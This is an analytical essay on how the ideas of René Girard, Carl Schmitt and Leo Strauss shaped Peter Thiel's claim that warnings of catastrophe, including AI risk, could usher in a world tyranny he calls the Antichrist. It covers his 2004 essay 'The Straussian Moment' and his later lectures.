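# Girard, Schmitt and Strauss behind Peter Thiel's theology of AI risk

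## Girard on violence, Schmitt on the Antichrist, and how Thiel met both (to 1996)

Peter Thiel is a German-born American investor who co-founded the payments company PayPal and the data company Palantir and was Facebook's first outside investor. Since 2023 he has argued that people who hear constant warnings of technological catastrophe, including from AI, may accept a worldwide tyranny in exchange for safety. He identifies that tyranny with the Antichrist, the false saviour who in Christian prophecy rules before the end of the world. In an interview quoted in The Nerd Reich's *Is Peter Thiel the Antichrist?*, Thiel described the tyranny's method to the New York Times columnist Ross Douthat: "You talk about existential risk nonstop". Existential risk is the risk of human extinction or of a collapse without recovery. *Is Peter Thiel the Antichrist?* (Smiley, 2026) reports that by the start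 of December 2026 Thiel had given four more lectures on the Antichrist, on successive Mondays in Nashville.

Much of Thiel's vocabulary comes from two twentieth-century Catholic thinkers, the French literary scholar René Girard and the German jurist Carl Schmitt. Thiel met Girard's ideas at Stanford University, and through Girard's circle he encountered a theologian's critique of Schmitt.

### Girard: how a quarrel becomes a crowd

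Girard (1923–2015) came from Avignon and spent his career at American universities, the last of them Stanford. He began by studying novels, and noticed that characters in Cervantes, Stendhal and Proust usually want a thing because somebody they admire or envy wants it. He developed this observation into mimetic theory, the theory that people copy their desires from one another and that violence follows.

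Girard thought that people are born with needs such as hunger and thirst but learn what else to want by watching others. COV&R (1996), the bulletin of the Colloquium on Violence and Religion, the association of Girard scholars, reports that he told a Stanford conference in June 1996, "Man is the creature who does not know what to desire." He added that it would be absurd to condemn copied desire, since children become human by imitating parents and teachers. Conflict starts when the model and the imitator are close enough to reach for the same object and cannot share it. The model then becomes a rival, whose resistance makes the object look even more valuable.

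Suppose two neighbours, Ada and Bruno, have never used a nearby strip of pasture. Then Ada fences it. Bruno, who has walked past the strip for years, now wants it, and his offer persuades Ada that she was right to fence it. He moves her posts at night, and she moves his. He kills a dog and she kills two. By now nobody mentions the pasture, because each is copying the other's blows, and a visitor would find it hard to tell them apart. Cousins take sides, then fall out among themselves, and the village is close to what Thomas Hobbes called the war of all against all.

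Then a well goes bad, and one of Bruno's cousins accuses a lame pedlar who came through that week. Ada has believed nothing from that family in a year, but she repeats the accusation. So does the next person, and each new accuser makes it more convincing. Two people who copy each other's desire for a field become rivals because they can't both have it, but they can copy each other's hatred of a man without competing. The villagers stop fighting one another and turn on the pedlar together. They stone him, Ada and Bruno side by side, and the village is quiet that night.

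Girard called this the scapegoat mechanism, and he insisted that it works only if the people doing it don't know they are doing it. Ada and Bruno must believe that the pedlar is guilty. The quiet afterwards looks like proof, because the trouble came and left with him. A few generations later, the village tells of a sorcerer who poisoned the water and whose death brought rain, and perhaps it sacrifices a goat at the spot every year. Girard thought that myths were the murderers' accounts of such killings and that rituals repeated the killings in a controlled form. He read the story of Oedipus this way. A city suffers a plague, finds a limping outsider guilty of killing his father and marrying his mother, drives him out and recovers. Most readers accept that Oedipus is guilty, but Girard saw the verdict as a mob's accusation against a scapegoat.

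Girard's claim about founding murders is hard to check, because the only witnesses are people who, on his theory, misremember them. He can count a myth that shows a lynching as confirmation and still explain one that doesn't by saying the tellers covered it up well. That is a serious weakness in a theory meant to explain the origin of all human culture. His account of rivalry is easier to check, since people can watch rivalry happen. In the 1996 lecture, as COV&R summarises it, Girard applied that account to the Balkan wars, drawing on the sociologist Rogers Brubaker, whose model he thought very close to a mimetic one. Serbian leaders needed the spectacle of a militantly nationalist Croatia to rouse the Serbs living there, and they found it easily because Croatian nationalists were already imitating Serbian ones. Hostility grew as the two sides became more alike. Girard also denied in the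 lecture that people have any biological compulsion to make war, arguing that they learn to fight from one another.

### What the Gospels disclose, and what follows

On Girard's reading, the Bible contains the same murders but presents the victims as innocent instead of guilty. Leslie's *From Philosophy to Power* lists Girard's usual examples from the Hebrew scriptures: the Psalms, Joseph and his brothers, and the Suffering Servant of Isaiah. The Gospels go furthest. They include everything that belongs to a mob killing, down to the detail in Luke that Herod and Pilate, who had been enemies, became friends on the day of the crucifixion. But a small group of followers breaks with the crowd and says that the victim was innocent. Once people have heard this story often enough, they start to recognise other victims too, and killing a victim no longer brings peace to a crowd that half suspects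 he is innocent.

Scapegoating was cruel and rested on a lie, but it did stop fights. Christianity undermines it, yet people go on copying and competing as before. They can give up rivalry and retaliation, as the Gospels ask, or they can watch the violence grow. Girard called the second outcome apocalypse, which in Greek means "unveiling", and he insisted that its violence comes from humans, not God.

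Concern for victims can also be used to justify violence, since everyone who attacks claims to be defending somebody. Leslie, who belonged to a reading group around Girard in the 1990s and taped its meetings, quotes him as saying in February 1993 that "the only way you can be violent is against the violent ones".

Girard's best-known remarks on the Antichrist grow out of this thought. They fill a few pages near the end of *I See Satan Fall Like Lightning*, which appeared in French in 1999, after the period covered here. Girard describes two ways of fighting the Christian concern for victims. The Nazis fought it openly and tried to destroy it through mass killing. The other way, which he thinks is stronger, is to adopt the cause of victims, push it further than the churches do, and accuse Christianity itself of persecution. He says the New Testament calls this the Antichrist, who boasts of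 bringing the peace and tolerance that Christianity promised but failed to deliver. Girard expects it to bring back pagan practices, and he counts abortion and euthanasia among them, so the passage comes close to ordinary conservative complaint. The passage is about a moral outlook and doesn't mention world government or people who fear technology.

*Battling to the End* (2007), a book of conversations with the publisher Benoît Chantre, is darker. Its subject is Carl von Clausewitz, the Prussian officer who described war as a duel in which each side's response to the other pushes both towards extremes. Clausewitz believed that politics and friction usually keep real wars from going that far. Girard thought these restraints no longer worked. With nuclear weapons and post-2001 terrorism in mind, he wrote that violence "can no longer be checked" and that in this sense the apocalypse has begun.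 He left room for legitimate political action but expected no rescue from it, and he thought each person individually had a duty to "hold back the worst".

### The restrainer in 2 Thessalonians

The phrase about holding back comes from the Bible's Second Letter to the Thessalonians, which addresses Christians who believe that the day of the Lord has already arrived. Its author, writing under the name of Paul, replies that a "man of lawlessness" must come first, who will seat himself in the temple and declare himself God. Something restrains this man for now, the author tells them, and "you know what" it is (2:6). Later readers have never been sure what this restrainer, the katechon, is, partly because the Greek makes it a neuter thing in verse 6 and a masculine person in verse 7.

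Genealogies of Modernity's *On Not Counting on the Katechon, Part I* notes that Christians from Tertullian onwards, around the year 200, took the man of lawlessness to be the Antichrist. The most common early guess was that the restrainer was the Roman Empire, and Tertullian explained that Christians prayed for the empire because its survival delayed the horrors of the end. Augustine, two centuries later, reported this reading among others and admitted that he did not know what the restrainer was. Theodoret of Cyrrhus, and much later Calvin, thought it was the preaching of the Gospel, which had to reach every nation before the end. Some modern scholars have proposed Paul himself. The choice matters greatly for politics, because a later empire might inherit Rome's role as restrainer, but no government could take over that role from preaching.

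On any reading, a restrainer who delays the Antichrist also delays Christ's return, because Christ returns after the Antichrist has appeared. Partly for this reason, the Innsbruck theologian Wolfgang Palaver (2025), in *Desacralize the Katechon, Do Not Create Empires!*, thinks the passage is foreign to Paul. In the first letter, Paul warns that destruction will overtake those who promise "peace and security" (5:3), and a restrainer offers security. Maarten Menken dates the second letter between the year 80 and the early second century, while Klaus Berger and Christiane Nord date it between 50 and 56. Palaver argues that on either dating it does not represent Paul's own theology.

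Girard also took up the term, and Palaver traces how his use of it changed. At one point he said that the katechon keeps a little of the old sacrificial order, without which nothing would prevent absolute violence. In *I See Satan Fall Like Lightning* he borrowed a pun from the philosopher Jean-Pierre Dupuy, saying that the restrainer "contains" violence because it both holds violence in check and has violence inside it. In the French edition he then credits the delay of the apocalypse perhaps above all to individuals who renounce retaliation. The English translation omits that sentence, and with it Girard's least political answer to the question of who the restrainer is.

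### Schmitt: enemies, empires and Hitler

Carl Schmitt (1888–1985), a constitutional lawyer from a Catholic family, held that the main concepts of the modern state are secularized theological concepts. The study of politics through religious concepts is still called political theology, the name he used for it.

In *The Concept of the Political* (1927), Schmitt argued that the friend–enemy distinction defines politics, as good and evil define morality and profit and loss define economics. The enemy need not be wicked or ugly, and may be a good trading partner. It is enough that he is alien in a way that could lead to war and killing. Schmitt added that a people that stops deciding who its friends and enemies are does not abolish the distinction, because another people will decide for it.

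Schmitt's fear of a unified world follows from this. Humanity as a whole has no enemy, at least on this planet, so a state that claims to fight for humanity declares its opponents to be outside it. Schmitt expected such wars to be the cruellest of all. He thought that if a single authority ever governed the whole earth, politics would disappear and leave only administration, trade and amusement, and he asked who would hold the terrifying power that such an organisation implied. He also expressed this fear in biblical terms, describing a world order that promises peace and security to everyone as the order of the Antichrist. Antisemitism runs through all these ideas, as Schmitt saw Jews at work wherever universalism, liberalism and economic thinking gained ground.

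One can accept the point about wars for humanity without accepting the rest of the argument. The friend–enemy distinction implies at most that a one-world state would not be political in Schmitt's sense, not that it must be a tyranny. Readers who do not value enmity may wonder what they would lose in such a state.

If the Antichrist is a world order, the restrainer must be a power strong enough to prevent one, and Schmitt searched history for it. In a passage that Raschke quotes in *What Is the New Nomos of the Earth?*, he wrote that the Christian empire of the Middle Ages always had "its own end" in view, and he called the restrainer the decisive idea behind its continuity. In a postwar notebook he maintained that one must be able to name a restrainer for every epoch since Christ, because the post had never been vacant, or else we would not be here. This claim cannot be proved wrong, since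 whatever power existed at the time qualifies. *Zu Carl Schmitts Geschichtsbild nach dem Zweiten Weltkrieg* (2006) draws the awkward conclusion that for half a century the restrainer may have been the Soviet Union.

For some years Schmitt's candidate for the restrainer was Nazi Germany. He joined the Nazi party in May 1933, defended Hitler's murders of the summer of 1934 as an act of justice, and in 1936 organised a conference against Jewish influence in German law. The SS newspaper attacked him that year as an opportunist and he lost his party offices, though he kept his chair in Berlin. The German weekly Jungle World, reviewing his diaries, finds that in a note from Easter 1943 Nazi Germany still seems to be a possible restrainer, this time against democracy and the "technicisation" of the earth, which he expected to end in Americanism or Bolshevism.

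It is unclear from the dates whether the theology led Schmitt to Hitler. According to Palaver, Schmitt referred to the katechon from 1936 onwards, three years after he joined the Nazi party. Schmitt later claimed to have had the theory since 1932, but by then he had good reason to present his motive as theological rather than careerist.

After the war Schmitt lost his chair and wrote *The Nomos of the Earth* (1950). "Nomos" is his Greek term for the way an age divides up land and founds its law on the division. Most of the book is a history of international law. It begins with the religious unity of medieval Europe, then turns to the sovereign territorial states of 1648, which limited their wars with one another while treating the Americas as free for the taking. It goes on to the universalism of the League of Nations, which Schmitt deplored. He then asked what could replace the lost European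 order. In a 1955 essay, reprinted in the English edition, he considered a single master of the world and an American-run balance, but favoured several large blocs that hold each other in check. He had already used this idea in 1939 to justify German domination of central Europe, citing the Monroe Doctrine as his precedent.

Most commentators take the blocs to be the last form of Schmitt's katechon, or restrainer. Uchaev (2023) disagrees in *The Concept of Katechon in the Thought of Carl Schmitt*. He reads the katechon as opposing both the false unity of technology and trade and a world of hostile camps. In his view, it points towards a unity under two authorities, one spiritual and one secular, though he concedes that Schmitt never worked this out in detail.

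### Stanford, to 1996

Thiel took both his degrees at Stanford, first in philosophy and then in law. *Le cas Peter Thiel* (2026) describes a student who was out of place in the university's progressive culture and was captivated by Girard in the late 1980s and early 1990s. Robert Hamerton-Kelly, a Methodist minister and New Testament scholar, brought Thiel into Girard's inner circle. According to Raven Foundation's *Robert Hamerton-Kelly*, he was dean of the chapel at Stanford and a researcher at its arms control centre, where he lectured on just war and the ethics of nuclear deterrence.

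Hamerton-Kelly organised the reading group that Leslie taped. Girard led about ten people every two weeks in a trailer left over from the 1989 earthquake. Leslie remembers Thiel, then in his twenties, as intelligent and fully engaged, and has no doubt that his enthusiasm for Girard was sincere. He also thinks Thiel picked up Hamerton-Kelly's grim version of the theory, in which imitation automatically leads to violence and talk of good imitation is naïve. Leslie opposes Thiel's politics, is writing some thirty years later, and admits that he paused his recorder when Hamerton-Kelly spoke. But the difference he describes between this version and a gentler one is real, and Girard's 1996 remarks on parents and teachers are closer to the gentler one.

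Palaver came into this circle as a critic of Schmitt. He began this work while at Stanford in 1991 and 1992, and in 1994 the Innsbruck theologian Raymund Schwager persuaded him to give a paper on the katechon, arguing that nobody knew about it. The published version is about Hobbes. In a passage quoted by Experimental Theology's *The Antichrist and the Katechon* (2025), Palaver compares Hobbes's state, which exists to prevent civil war permanently, to the gods who keep chaotic monsters in check in the Book of Job and in Egyptian myth. A conference programme in COV&R (1995) lists Hamerton-Kelly and Palaver as consecutive speakers, with Palaver speaking on Schmitt.

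Laura Bullard wrote in Wired in September 2025 that Thiel heard Palaver give a paper on Schmitt at a conference in 1996. Hamerton-Kelly organised the Girard scholars' annual meeting at Stanford that June. The Austrian magazine Falter, as relayed in The Nerd Reich's *Peter Thiel Antichrist Fiasco Sparks International Concern*, dates Thiel and Palaver's first meeting to the early 1990s. Both accounts may be right, since Palaver was at Stanford while Thiel was finishing law school. Few Americans then knew much about Schmitt. In the Telos article *Carl Schmitt on Nomos and Space*, Palaver (1996) attributed this to Schmitt's record under the Nazis, which had made him an outlaw among academics.

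Palaver accepts more of Schmitt than one might expect. He starts from the fear of a world state. If politics depends on enmity, a united humanity ends politics, and Schmitt saw the Antichrist in the power that would unite humanity by promising peace. To hold that power back, Schmitt looked for a strong state that would keep the world divided. He took Hitler for the restrainer and went to work for him out of fear of the Antichrist. But Hitler was a tyrant bent on conquest who recognised no law above his own will. He was much closer to the man of lawlessness than to the restrainer, and closer to an Antichrist than anyone else in Schmitt's century.

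Palaver uses Girard to explain why this was more than one man's bad judgement. A people that unites against a common enemy is doing what Ada and Bruno did to the pedlar, except that the victim is across a border. The restrainer works the same way, using a smaller violence to hold off a larger one, and it has no built-in limit to stop it from growing into what it was meant to prevent. Palaver meant this as a warning against Schmitt. He returned to the subject in *Carl Schmitt's 'Apocalyptic' Resistance against Global Civil War* (2007), a chapter of *Politics and Apocalypse*. The same book contains "The Straussian Moment", in which Thiel uses Schmitt to help understand the attacks of 11 September 2001.

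## "The Straussian Moment": the argument of Thiel's essay of 2004

Thiel presented the essay in July 2004 at a private seminar at Stanford, which he organised with Hamerton-Kelly and paid for himself. Bullard, in *The Real Stakes, and Real Story, of Peter Thiel's Antichrist Obsession*, counts eight participants, including Girard and Palaver, with Thiel at the head of the table. Palaver had suggested the theme, "Politics and Apocalypse". Thiel was 36 and rich from the sale of PayPal, and he had founded Palantir the year before. The essay takes its title from Leo Strauss, a German-Jewish political philosopher who taught in the United States. Leslie remembers Thiel giving Girard's reading group a talk on Strauss in the 1990s, in which he tried out parts of the essay. The seminar papers came out as a book in 2007, with money from Thiel's hedge fund.

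### What Locke left out

*The Straussian Moment* begins with the social class of the men who attacked New York and Washington. After 1945, Western governments and banks sent hundreds of billions of dollars to poor countries, partly in the belief that prosperity would keep the peace. If that were right, Thiel argues, the attack should have come from the slums of Rio or from Tibetan yak herders. It came from upper-middle-class Saudis, many of them with degrees, and their leader, Osama bin Laden, had inherited a fortune. Thiel concludes that political thought built on economic motives, which he finds in Adam Smith as much as in Marx, is incomplete. That is about as much as the example can support, since bin Laden's case shows that money doesn't pacify everyone, but it could still pacify a great many people.

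Thiel then asks how the West came to forget that people kill for other reasons. In an older tradition, people asked what a good life is and gave two incompatible answers, the citizen's and the Christian's. By the seventeenth century Europeans were fighting over the answers. The Peace of Westphalia of 1648 left religion to each sovereign, and it became impolite to ask what a good life is.

John Locke, the English philosopher whom Thiel treats as practically the founder of the United States, built a political system on silence about human nature. Thiel's account of him relies heavily on the French philosopher Pierre Manent. Locke holds that we can observe what people do but can never know their true nature, which remains an unknown "X". Nobody can know what people ought to want, so nobody has the standing to overrule them, and Locke derives strong rights to worship, speak and trade from this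 ignorance. Locke argued that Christ had concealed his meaning so that the authorities would let him live and teach, and Thiel remarks that the description also fits Locke, who made his own case quietly.

The bargain also postponed questions such as whether the first owners of property acquired it honestly. Locke thought this hardly mattered, because human labour creates most of the value in things. Thiel's counterexample is oil, because most of its value is already in the ground, and he thinks despots took it. Bin Laden, who refused to postpone the religious questions, came from a family whose fortune grew during the Saudi oil boom, so Locke's theory did not fit the source of his wealth.

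### Schmitt's enemy, and the price of fighting him

Schmitt agrees with Locke that people will never settle the largest questions, but he thinks they have to take sides on them anyway. Thiel imagines Schmitt answering bin Laden with a new crusade. He observes that bin Laden could have borrowed the speeches of Oliver Cromwell or of the pope who launched the First Crusade. Western leaders talk instead about police action against a few criminals. Thiel finds this troubling because people who value their lives above everything else will run from those who don't, and a side that keeps running eventually loses.

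He then supposes that the West could recover the crusaders' faith and fight as ferociously as its enemy. It would win by giving up whatever had distinguished it from that enemy. "One must choose one's enemies well, for one will soon be just like them," he writes. The same kind of rivalry made Ada and Bruno hard to tell apart, although Thiel has not yet introduced Girard in the essay. On Schmitt's assumptions, Thiel concludes, "the West must lose the war or lose its identity".

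Leslie says that Thiel labeled Islam the "providential enemy of the West" and called for a holy war. This is a misreading, because the phrase is part of a supposition that Thiel introduces to show where it leads. But Hamerton-Kelly was also uneasy. Leslie reports that in his introduction to the book, Hamerton-Kelly called Schmitt's definition of politics "marvelously clarifying" because it shows that politics, defined this way, is sacrificial.

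Leslie is more convincing about what Thiel leaves out. Thiel says that nuclear weapons made Schmitt's "incredibly drastic solutions" impossible after 1945. As Bullard observes, Thiel's discussion of Schmitt never mentions Hitler or the Nazis. The omission is odd because Schmitt's career is the best available evidence for Thiel's own warning about enemies. Palaver had made that case to the Girard scholars in 1996, with Thiel in the audience.

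Thiel considers whether everyone could give up politics at once, since one side cannot safely disarm alone. The philosopher Alexandre Kojève expected history to end this way, with people building houses as birds build nests and no longer quarrelling about anything. Thiel pairs him with Schmitt, who feared that a world given over to amusement would fall to the Antichrist and his promise of "peace and security". The passage Thiel quotes includes the line "God created the world; the Antichrist counterfeits it." Thiel compares such a world to *The Matrix*, the film in which machines keep people content inside a simulation. He thinks people would forget that they have souls in exchange for this comfort.

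Thiel relied on secondary sources for his discussion of the Antichrist. Josué Molina's Spanish translation, *El Momento Straussiano* (Thiel, 2007), keeps the essay's hundred endnotes, and those on the Antichrist cite Heinrich Meier, a German scholar who wrote one book on Schmitt's theology and another on his exchange with Strauss. None of the notes cites Palaver. Bullard thinks Palaver's 1996 paper influenced the essay, and it may well have. But Palaver told her that Thiel already knew of Schmitt through Strauss when the two men met, and Thiel could have taken the Antichrist material from Meier's books without Palaver.

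### Strauss and the historian who hid his meaning

Thiel rejects Locke's peace because it leaves the West unable to explain why it should defend itself, and Schmitt's war because it would destroy what it was meant to defend. He then looks to Strauss for a way between them.

Strauss believed that many great philosophers practised esoteric writing, hiding their real teaching from most readers and showing it to careful ones. Thiel retells an example from Strauss's *Persecution and the Art of Writing* (1952). A historian lives in a totalitarian country, belongs to its only party and is under no suspicion. His research leads him to doubt the government's account of the history of religion. He can't say so, so he writes a passionate defence of the official view. Somewhere in the middle he puts three or four sentences in a livelier style that make a thoughtful young reader stop and go back. The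 censor, whom Strauss assumes to be less intelligent than that reader, passes the book. The historian might instead have a disreputable character state the dangerous truth, which would explain why old books contain so many interesting devils and drunkards.

Esoteric writing protects the writer, and it also protects society from harmful truths. One such truth concerns how states begin. Romulus founded Rome after killing his brother, and in Genesis Cain builds the first city after killing Abel. Strauss wonders whether any great society was founded without such a crime. At first he seems to exempt the United States, but a few pages later he alludes to the Louisiana Purchase and the fate of the Native Americans.

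Thiel also takes from Strauss a view about emergencies. Strauss held that some ends are better than others everywhere and always, but that no rule of action holds in every case. A decent society keeps its rules in ordinary times, but when its existence is at stake, its actions will depend partly on what a savage enemy forces it to do, and there are "no assignable limits to what might become just reprisals". The same may apply to subversives at home. Schmitt would base politics on such emergencies, while Strauss thought them real but regrettable and preferred not to discuss them openly.

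Thiel doubts that this can work. He says that "the Straussian project sets out to preserve the katechon" but turns into a "hastener against its will", speeding up what it means to delay. This is the only sentence in the essay that uses "katechon", Schmitt's word for the restrainer, and Thiel found the phrase about the hastener in Meier. Generations later, a schoolmaster in Ada and Bruno's village might work out that the sorcerer of the legend was a harmless pedlar. Because he values the peace that the yearly sacrifice keeps, he tells only his cleverest pupils. But those pupils will run the village one day, and none of them will be able to perform the sacrifice with conviction. In the same way, a Straussian who trains a country's future leaders to see the crime at its foundation makes it harder for them to defend the country wholeheartedly. The restrainer here seems to be the political order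 itself, together with people's unreflective loyalty to it. Thiel does not apply the word to any particular state or ruler.

Thiel sees a second obstacle in the American constitution, whose checks and balances stop any ambitious person from rebuilding the republic. "Still, there are more possibilities for action than first appear," he writes, and he turns to the secret services. Strauss had said that even the most just society needs espionage, and that espionage means suspending certain rules of natural right. The essay opens with Tennyson's vision of a "Parliament of man", and Thiel now says he disagrees with Tennyson only about means. In place of the United Nations, with its endless debates, he recommends Echelon, the signals-interception network run by the United States and four English-speaking allies. He describes it as the secret coordination of the world's intelligence services and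 calls it "the decisive path to a truly global pax Americana", although a few pages earlier the essay had presented global unity as the work of the Antichrist.

Both Bullard and Leslie quote from the passage that follows as though Thiel were simply proposing "a political framework that operates outside the checks and balances of representative democracy". In the essay, those words describe what liberal critics find subversive and immoral. Thiel replies that if American liberalism is incomplete, its criticism is "no longer quite so decisive". He is defending such a framework against an objection, which is less blunt than demanding one, but his defence would not have reassured those critics.

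Thiel ends the section on Strauss by quoting, in German and Latin, the last lines of *The Decline of the West* by Oswald Spengler, the German writer who predicted that democracy would give way to Caesarism, or rule by strongmen. In Leslie's translation, Caesarism "quietly and inexorably approaches", and people are free only to do what is necessary or to do nothing. Thiel says a Straussian can have no fundamental disagreement with this call for action.

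Botz-Bornstein complains in *Peter Thiel, The Matrix, and Retrofuturism* that after five pages on Strauss the reader still doesn't know what Strauss's solution is. This is a fair criticism of the essay's philosophy, but the essay's most concrete proposal is a policy one, in the Echelon passage.

### Why the moment is brief

Thiel uses Girard to argue that the Straussian "moment of triumph" may not last. Strauss's method depends on keeping some knowledge within a small circle. But if Girard is right that societies began with the killing of a scapegoat, and that the Bible has been exposing such killings, then this knowledge is already spreading and nobody can make it secret again. Girard's account also contradicts the social contract, the Enlightenment story in which warring people reason their way to peace. Thiel calls it the "fundamental lie of the Enlightenment" and adds that even its inventors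 did not believe anyone had signed such a contract.

Thiel is concerned with terrorism and nuclear weapons. He can just about imagine a handful of nuclear states deterring one another indefinitely. But he thinks countries want the bomb partly because countries they admire have it, so the number of nuclear states will not stay fixed. He uses "terrorism" to mean violence that has lost its last limits, including the distinction between killing others and killing oneself. The essay does not discuss AI risk, and Thiel does not blame people who warn of catastrophe, since he is giving such a warning himself.

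Thiel reduces the disagreement between Strauss and Girard to a question of time. Strauss, he thinks, would compare Girard to Nietzsche's madman, who announces the death of God to a crowd that isn't ready to hear it. On this Straussian view, most people in every age will refuse to believe in the founding murder, so a philosophical elite can keep the knowledge to itself, and the danger is a successful populariser. Manent, a follower of Strauss, accused Girard on this ground of bringing destruction disguised as non-violence. In Thiel's version of the Girardian reply, "there will come a day when there is no esoteric knowledge left", whether or not Girard keeps quiet, because people will learn it more plainly from events than from books.

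An essay on Thiel in the Winter 2024 issue of The European Conservative argues that this misstates Strauss. In its reading, Strauss asked whether such a day would come at all, and thought it would not, because neither human nature nor the distance between the wise and the many changes over time. The essay also rejects the link with Spengler, on the grounds that Strauss allowed for chance in politics but not destiny, and cared about the search for wisdom, which Spengler ignores in his finale in favour of blood and the will to power.

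### Strauss or Girard?

Thiel ends by asking what a "Christian statesman or stateswoman" should do while the modern age lasts. He rules out a return to the archaic world or to Schmitt's politics, and any real accommodation with the Enlightenment. He also rules out retreating into Bible study, since anyone who did so would no longer be a statesman. The statesman must instead judge how to mix violence and peace, and Thiel's advice is "in every close case, to side with peace". He gives no formula for recognising a close case. The word "close" is crucial because it leaves the statesman free to use force whenever the case for it seems clear, as it usually does after a terrorist attack. Molina's Spanish translation omits the word, which changes the advice to siding with peace in all cases.

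Leslie thinks that Thiel is copying Strauss's historian, and that the mild advice at the end is meant for the censor. In his view the real message is the passage from Spengler, which is four sentences long, like the hidden lines in Strauss's example, and which Thiel left in languages that few of his readers know. Leslie therefore reads the essay as a programme for rule outside democratic control. John Ganz, in his newsletter Unpopular Front, reaches a similar conclusion without looking for a hidden message. He finds Thiel cautious about Schmitt, but thinks that he embraces the coming Caesarism when he moves straight from Echelon to Spengler. In another post, however, Ganz describes the essay as setting out two violent possibilities, Schmitt's and Strauss's, before Thiel presents his own.

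Liberties' *Our Straussian Techocracy* (2026) adds a detail that Leslie missed, which is that Thiel did translate the Spengler passage in a footnote, but used ellipses to cut the words about Caesarism. This looks like concealment, though a strange kind, since the main text includes the full German. Liberties gives a better reason for caution about hidden meanings, because a reader who may dismiss any inconvenient passage as a disguise can make a text mean whatever he likes. Leslie's theory has this fault, since no ending could count against it if a peaceful one counts as evidence of a violent message. Liberties takes Thiel to favour Strauss's middle course, in which leaders profess liberal ideals in public and set them aside in private when survival requires it.

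The European Conservative reads the essay as an argument for Girard's superiority and asks why, then, Thiel named it after Strauss. The order of the argument does favour Girard, who comes last and explains why the earlier solutions fail. But Thiel says the statesman must diverge from Strauss in "one decisive respect", by knowing that the modern age will end, and Strauss never claimed that it was permanent. Thiel also does not rule out secret intelligence work at the end, as he does other courses. The most natural reading is that Girard is right about where history is going and Strauss remains a usable guide to governing in the meantime, with some extra weight given to peace. This reading requires no hidden message and is compatible with the Echelon proposal.

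Thiel's position in the essay also differs somewhat from Girard's politics. Leslie quotes an interview in *Le Monde* in which Girard said that the world after 11 September needed "a more reasonable, renewed ideology of liberalism and progress", whereas Thiel wrote that there could be no real accommodation with the Enlightenment. Leslie goes too far in claiming that Thiel also attributes to Girard the view that human nature is evil, because Thiel writes that there is nothing wrong with imitation in itself and that children learn to speak by it.

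Thiel returned to the essay in September 2019, in an interview with Peter Robinson of the Hoover Institution, a research centre at Stanford. According to the summary on the institution's programme page, *Peter Thiel on "The Straussian Moment"* (2019), he said that people still believe in the power of the will but no longer trust the intellect, and that they have abandoned the question of human nature. He also said, according to the same summary, that we want machines to think for us because we don't trust rationality. This is a complaint about people who have lost confidence in their own reasoning, and the summary mentions no danger from the machines. Perell's *Peter Thiel*, a page of quotations and paraphrases from the interview, has him repeating that the Enlightenment "white-washes violence". Thiel also told Robinson that nothing about history is automatic or deterministic. That is hard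 to reconcile with the Latin line at the end of the Spengler passage, which means that the fates lead the willing and drag the unwilling, but he may have changed his mind in the intervening fifteen years.

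## Why Thiel came to treat warnings of existential risk as a political danger (2023–2026)

In 2004 Thiel feared violence without limits and recommended secret cooperation between intelligence services as a defence. Twenty years later he thought governments had taken that defence too far. In February 2024 the economist Tyler Cowen, interviewing him for the podcast Conversations with Tyler, suggested that the world was more likely to fall into disorder than under one tyrant. Thiel replied that he would have been closer to that view just after 11 September, but that there had been less terrorism than people expected. Instead there was the Patriot Act, which widened the US government's surveillance powers, and "incredible tracking of money flows". He said that even an illegal Swiss bank account was now hard to have.

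Thiel had also found a new explanation for his old complaint that technology outside computing has slowed down. In the first of two interviews that the Hoover Institution recorded in October 2024, he attributed much of the slowdown to fear. In his account, people began to see science as a trap they were building for themselves after Hiroshima, and going slowly seemed better than racing towards Armageddon, his word for catastrophe through technology. Thiel partly agrees, and wonders whether a world with flying cars might have destroyed itself by now. But in the second interview he said that a society without growth turns nasty and drifts towards autocracy, because one person can gain only at another's expense.

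### From Paris to Nashville

Thiel lectured on these themes in Paris in 2023, the centenary of Girard's birth. In the Cowen interview he proposed adding "a one-world totalitarian government" to the usual list of existential risks, and explained how one might arise, starting from two novels written before the First World War. The Russian philosopher Vladimir Solovyov and the English priest Robert Hugh Benson each imagined an Antichrist who takes over the world, but neither could explain how. He gives hypnotic speeches, nobody remembers a word, and everyone submits. Thiel thinks that after 1945 a novelist could easily have explained the takeover. The Antichrist would talk constantly about Armageddon and offer to prevent it. Thiel's model was *One World or None*, a 1946 film that demanded worldwide control of atomic energy.

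In the Hoover interviews, Thiel pointed out that the film's title leaves no real choice, since nobody wants no world. He prefers to ask "Antichrist or Armageddon?" Both options sound bad, so people look for a third. He also conceded that effective altruists "are winning the argument" in Silicon Valley's debate about AI. Their movement tries to work out how to do the most good, and many of its members work on AI risk. Thiel took autonomous weapons especially seriously, because an enemy can jam a human operator's signal, which gives armies a reason to remove the operator.

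Thiel told Douthat in June 2025 that the call to stop science is what has "political resonance", and that the Antichrist is therefore far more likely to be someone like Greta Thunberg, the Swedish climate campaigner (Buchanan, 2026, *Vance’s Billionaire Mentor Predicts We Are ‘Sleepwalking Into Armageddon’*).

The San Francisco lectures followed that autumn. Fortune's *Peter Thiel is delivering 4 private sold-out lectures* (2025) describes four off-the-record sessions that Acts 17 Collective, a Christian non-profit, organised at the Commonwealth Club. Recordings leaked, and Reason's *I Listened to Over 7 Hours of Peter Thiel's Leaked Antichrist Lectures* (2025) found the lectures "surprisingly libertarian", with warnings about government overreach. The Washington Post's *What billionaire Peter Thiel said in his private ‘Antichrist lectures’* (2025) reports that he called Thunberg and critics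 of AI "legionnaires of the Antichrist". He named Eliezer Yudkowsky as one of those critics. Yudkowsky is an American writer who argues that superhuman AI would probably kill everyone, and Thiel once funded the institute he co-founded to work on the problem.

Thiel and Sam Wolfe published the idea in First Things in November 2025. In *Voyages to the End of the World*, they trace the Antichrist through four works of fiction, looking for hidden meanings much as Strauss did. Francis Bacon's *New Atlantis* (1626) describes an island of scientists who heal the sick and build submarines. Thiel and Wolfe translate the island's name, Bensalem, as "son of peace" or "son of safety", and argue that the man who really runs it is the Antichrist. Jonathan Swift answers Bacon in *Gulliver's Travels* with a flying island whose astronomers dread comets and whose king blocks the sun over people who don't pay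 their taxes.

Bacon's Antichrist rules through science, but the comic book *Watchmen* (1986–87) has a new kind of Antichrist who rules through fear of science. To prevent a nuclear war, the billionaire Adrian Veidt drops a fake alien on New York, killing millions, and the Americans and Soviets set up a world government to protect the planet. Thiel and Wolfe conclude that "the way to secure power is to scare us about the future". They recall Schmitt's remark that humanity has no enemy on this planet, and Veidt's alien gives humanity an enemy. The parallel with people who warn about AI is loose, though, because Veidt invented his alien, while Thiel accepts that the dangers of AI are partly real.

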